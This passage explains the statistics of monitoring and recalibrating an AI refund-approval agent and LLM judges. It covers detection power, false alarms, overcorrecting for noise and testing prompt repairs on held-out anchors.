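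The formula assumes that a check always detects the change. That is nearly true here, because a check with 250 borderline verdicts on each occasion would detect this shift of about 0.7 logits about 97% of the time. Smaller or gradual shifts take longer to detect. The calculation leaves out staff time and the cost of labelling anchors. It also leaves out the benefit of greater leniency. If approvals of valid requests rise from 90% to 95%, as in the earlier example, the agent pays 35 more deserved refunds a day.

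Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the agent never changes, daily tests at the 5% level raise about 18 alarms a year on average. Testing at the 1% level reduces this to about four, and each test still detects the 0.7-logit shift about 90% of the time.

### Corrections that chase noise

Correcting a steady agent after every check can make its approval rate vary. Suppose its true approval rate on borderline requests is 50%. A check of 250 verdicts gives 53% by chance, so the retailer makes the agent stricter by 3 points, and its true rate falls to 47%. The next check gives 45%, so the retailer makes it 5 points more lenient, and its true rate rises to 52%, when it would have stayed at 50% without the corrections.

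If the retailer corrects the full measured difference each time, the agent's true rate is always off by the error in the latest check, typically 3.2 points. Correcting only half of each difference reduces this error to about 1.8 points, but leaves half of any real shift in place after the first correction. It's usually better to wait until the difference exceeds a preset limit, then confirm it with a second set of anchors before recalibrating. This matters most for prompt changes, which the retailer can't make in exact amounts.

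Score correction has the same problem. Sunkavalli estimated a separate offset for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 from 100 essays, which reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost zero on average. Any single correction was still typically off by 6.6 points. That error is small compared with 133 points, but if the judge had shifted by only 5 points, the correction would probably have added more error than it removed.

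### Checking the repair on unused anchors

After the retailer rewrites a prompt to improve the agent's verdicts on certain anchors, it needs different anchors to test the repair fairly. One method Kleinkop and colleagues tested generates 12 new rubrics, compares them with the current one on the same small batch of cases, and keeps the best of the 13. Suppose all 13 give the correct verdict 80% of the time. On 100 anchors, each rubric's score would vary by about 4 points by chance, so the highest score would be about 87%. On new anchors, the rubric with that score would average 80%.

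The retailer should therefore set some anchors aside before it starts the repair, and use them only to test the final version. Li follows a similar rule in monitoring, and never uses the anchor set to calibrate the process that monitors live scores. The reserved anchors should include easy cases as well as borderline ones, because a prompt that fixes known mistakes can introduce errors on cases the agent used to handle correctly.

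The anchors used to test a repair should also include valid requests, because an agent that denied everything would score perfectly on invalid requests alone. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-approval rate of 10% from one of 18%, the retailer needs about 290 invalid anchors on each occasion. Distinguishing a 90% approval rate for valid requests from 95% takes about 430 valid anchors. If the repair fails and the retailer uses those results to revise the prompt again, it needs unused anchors for the next test.
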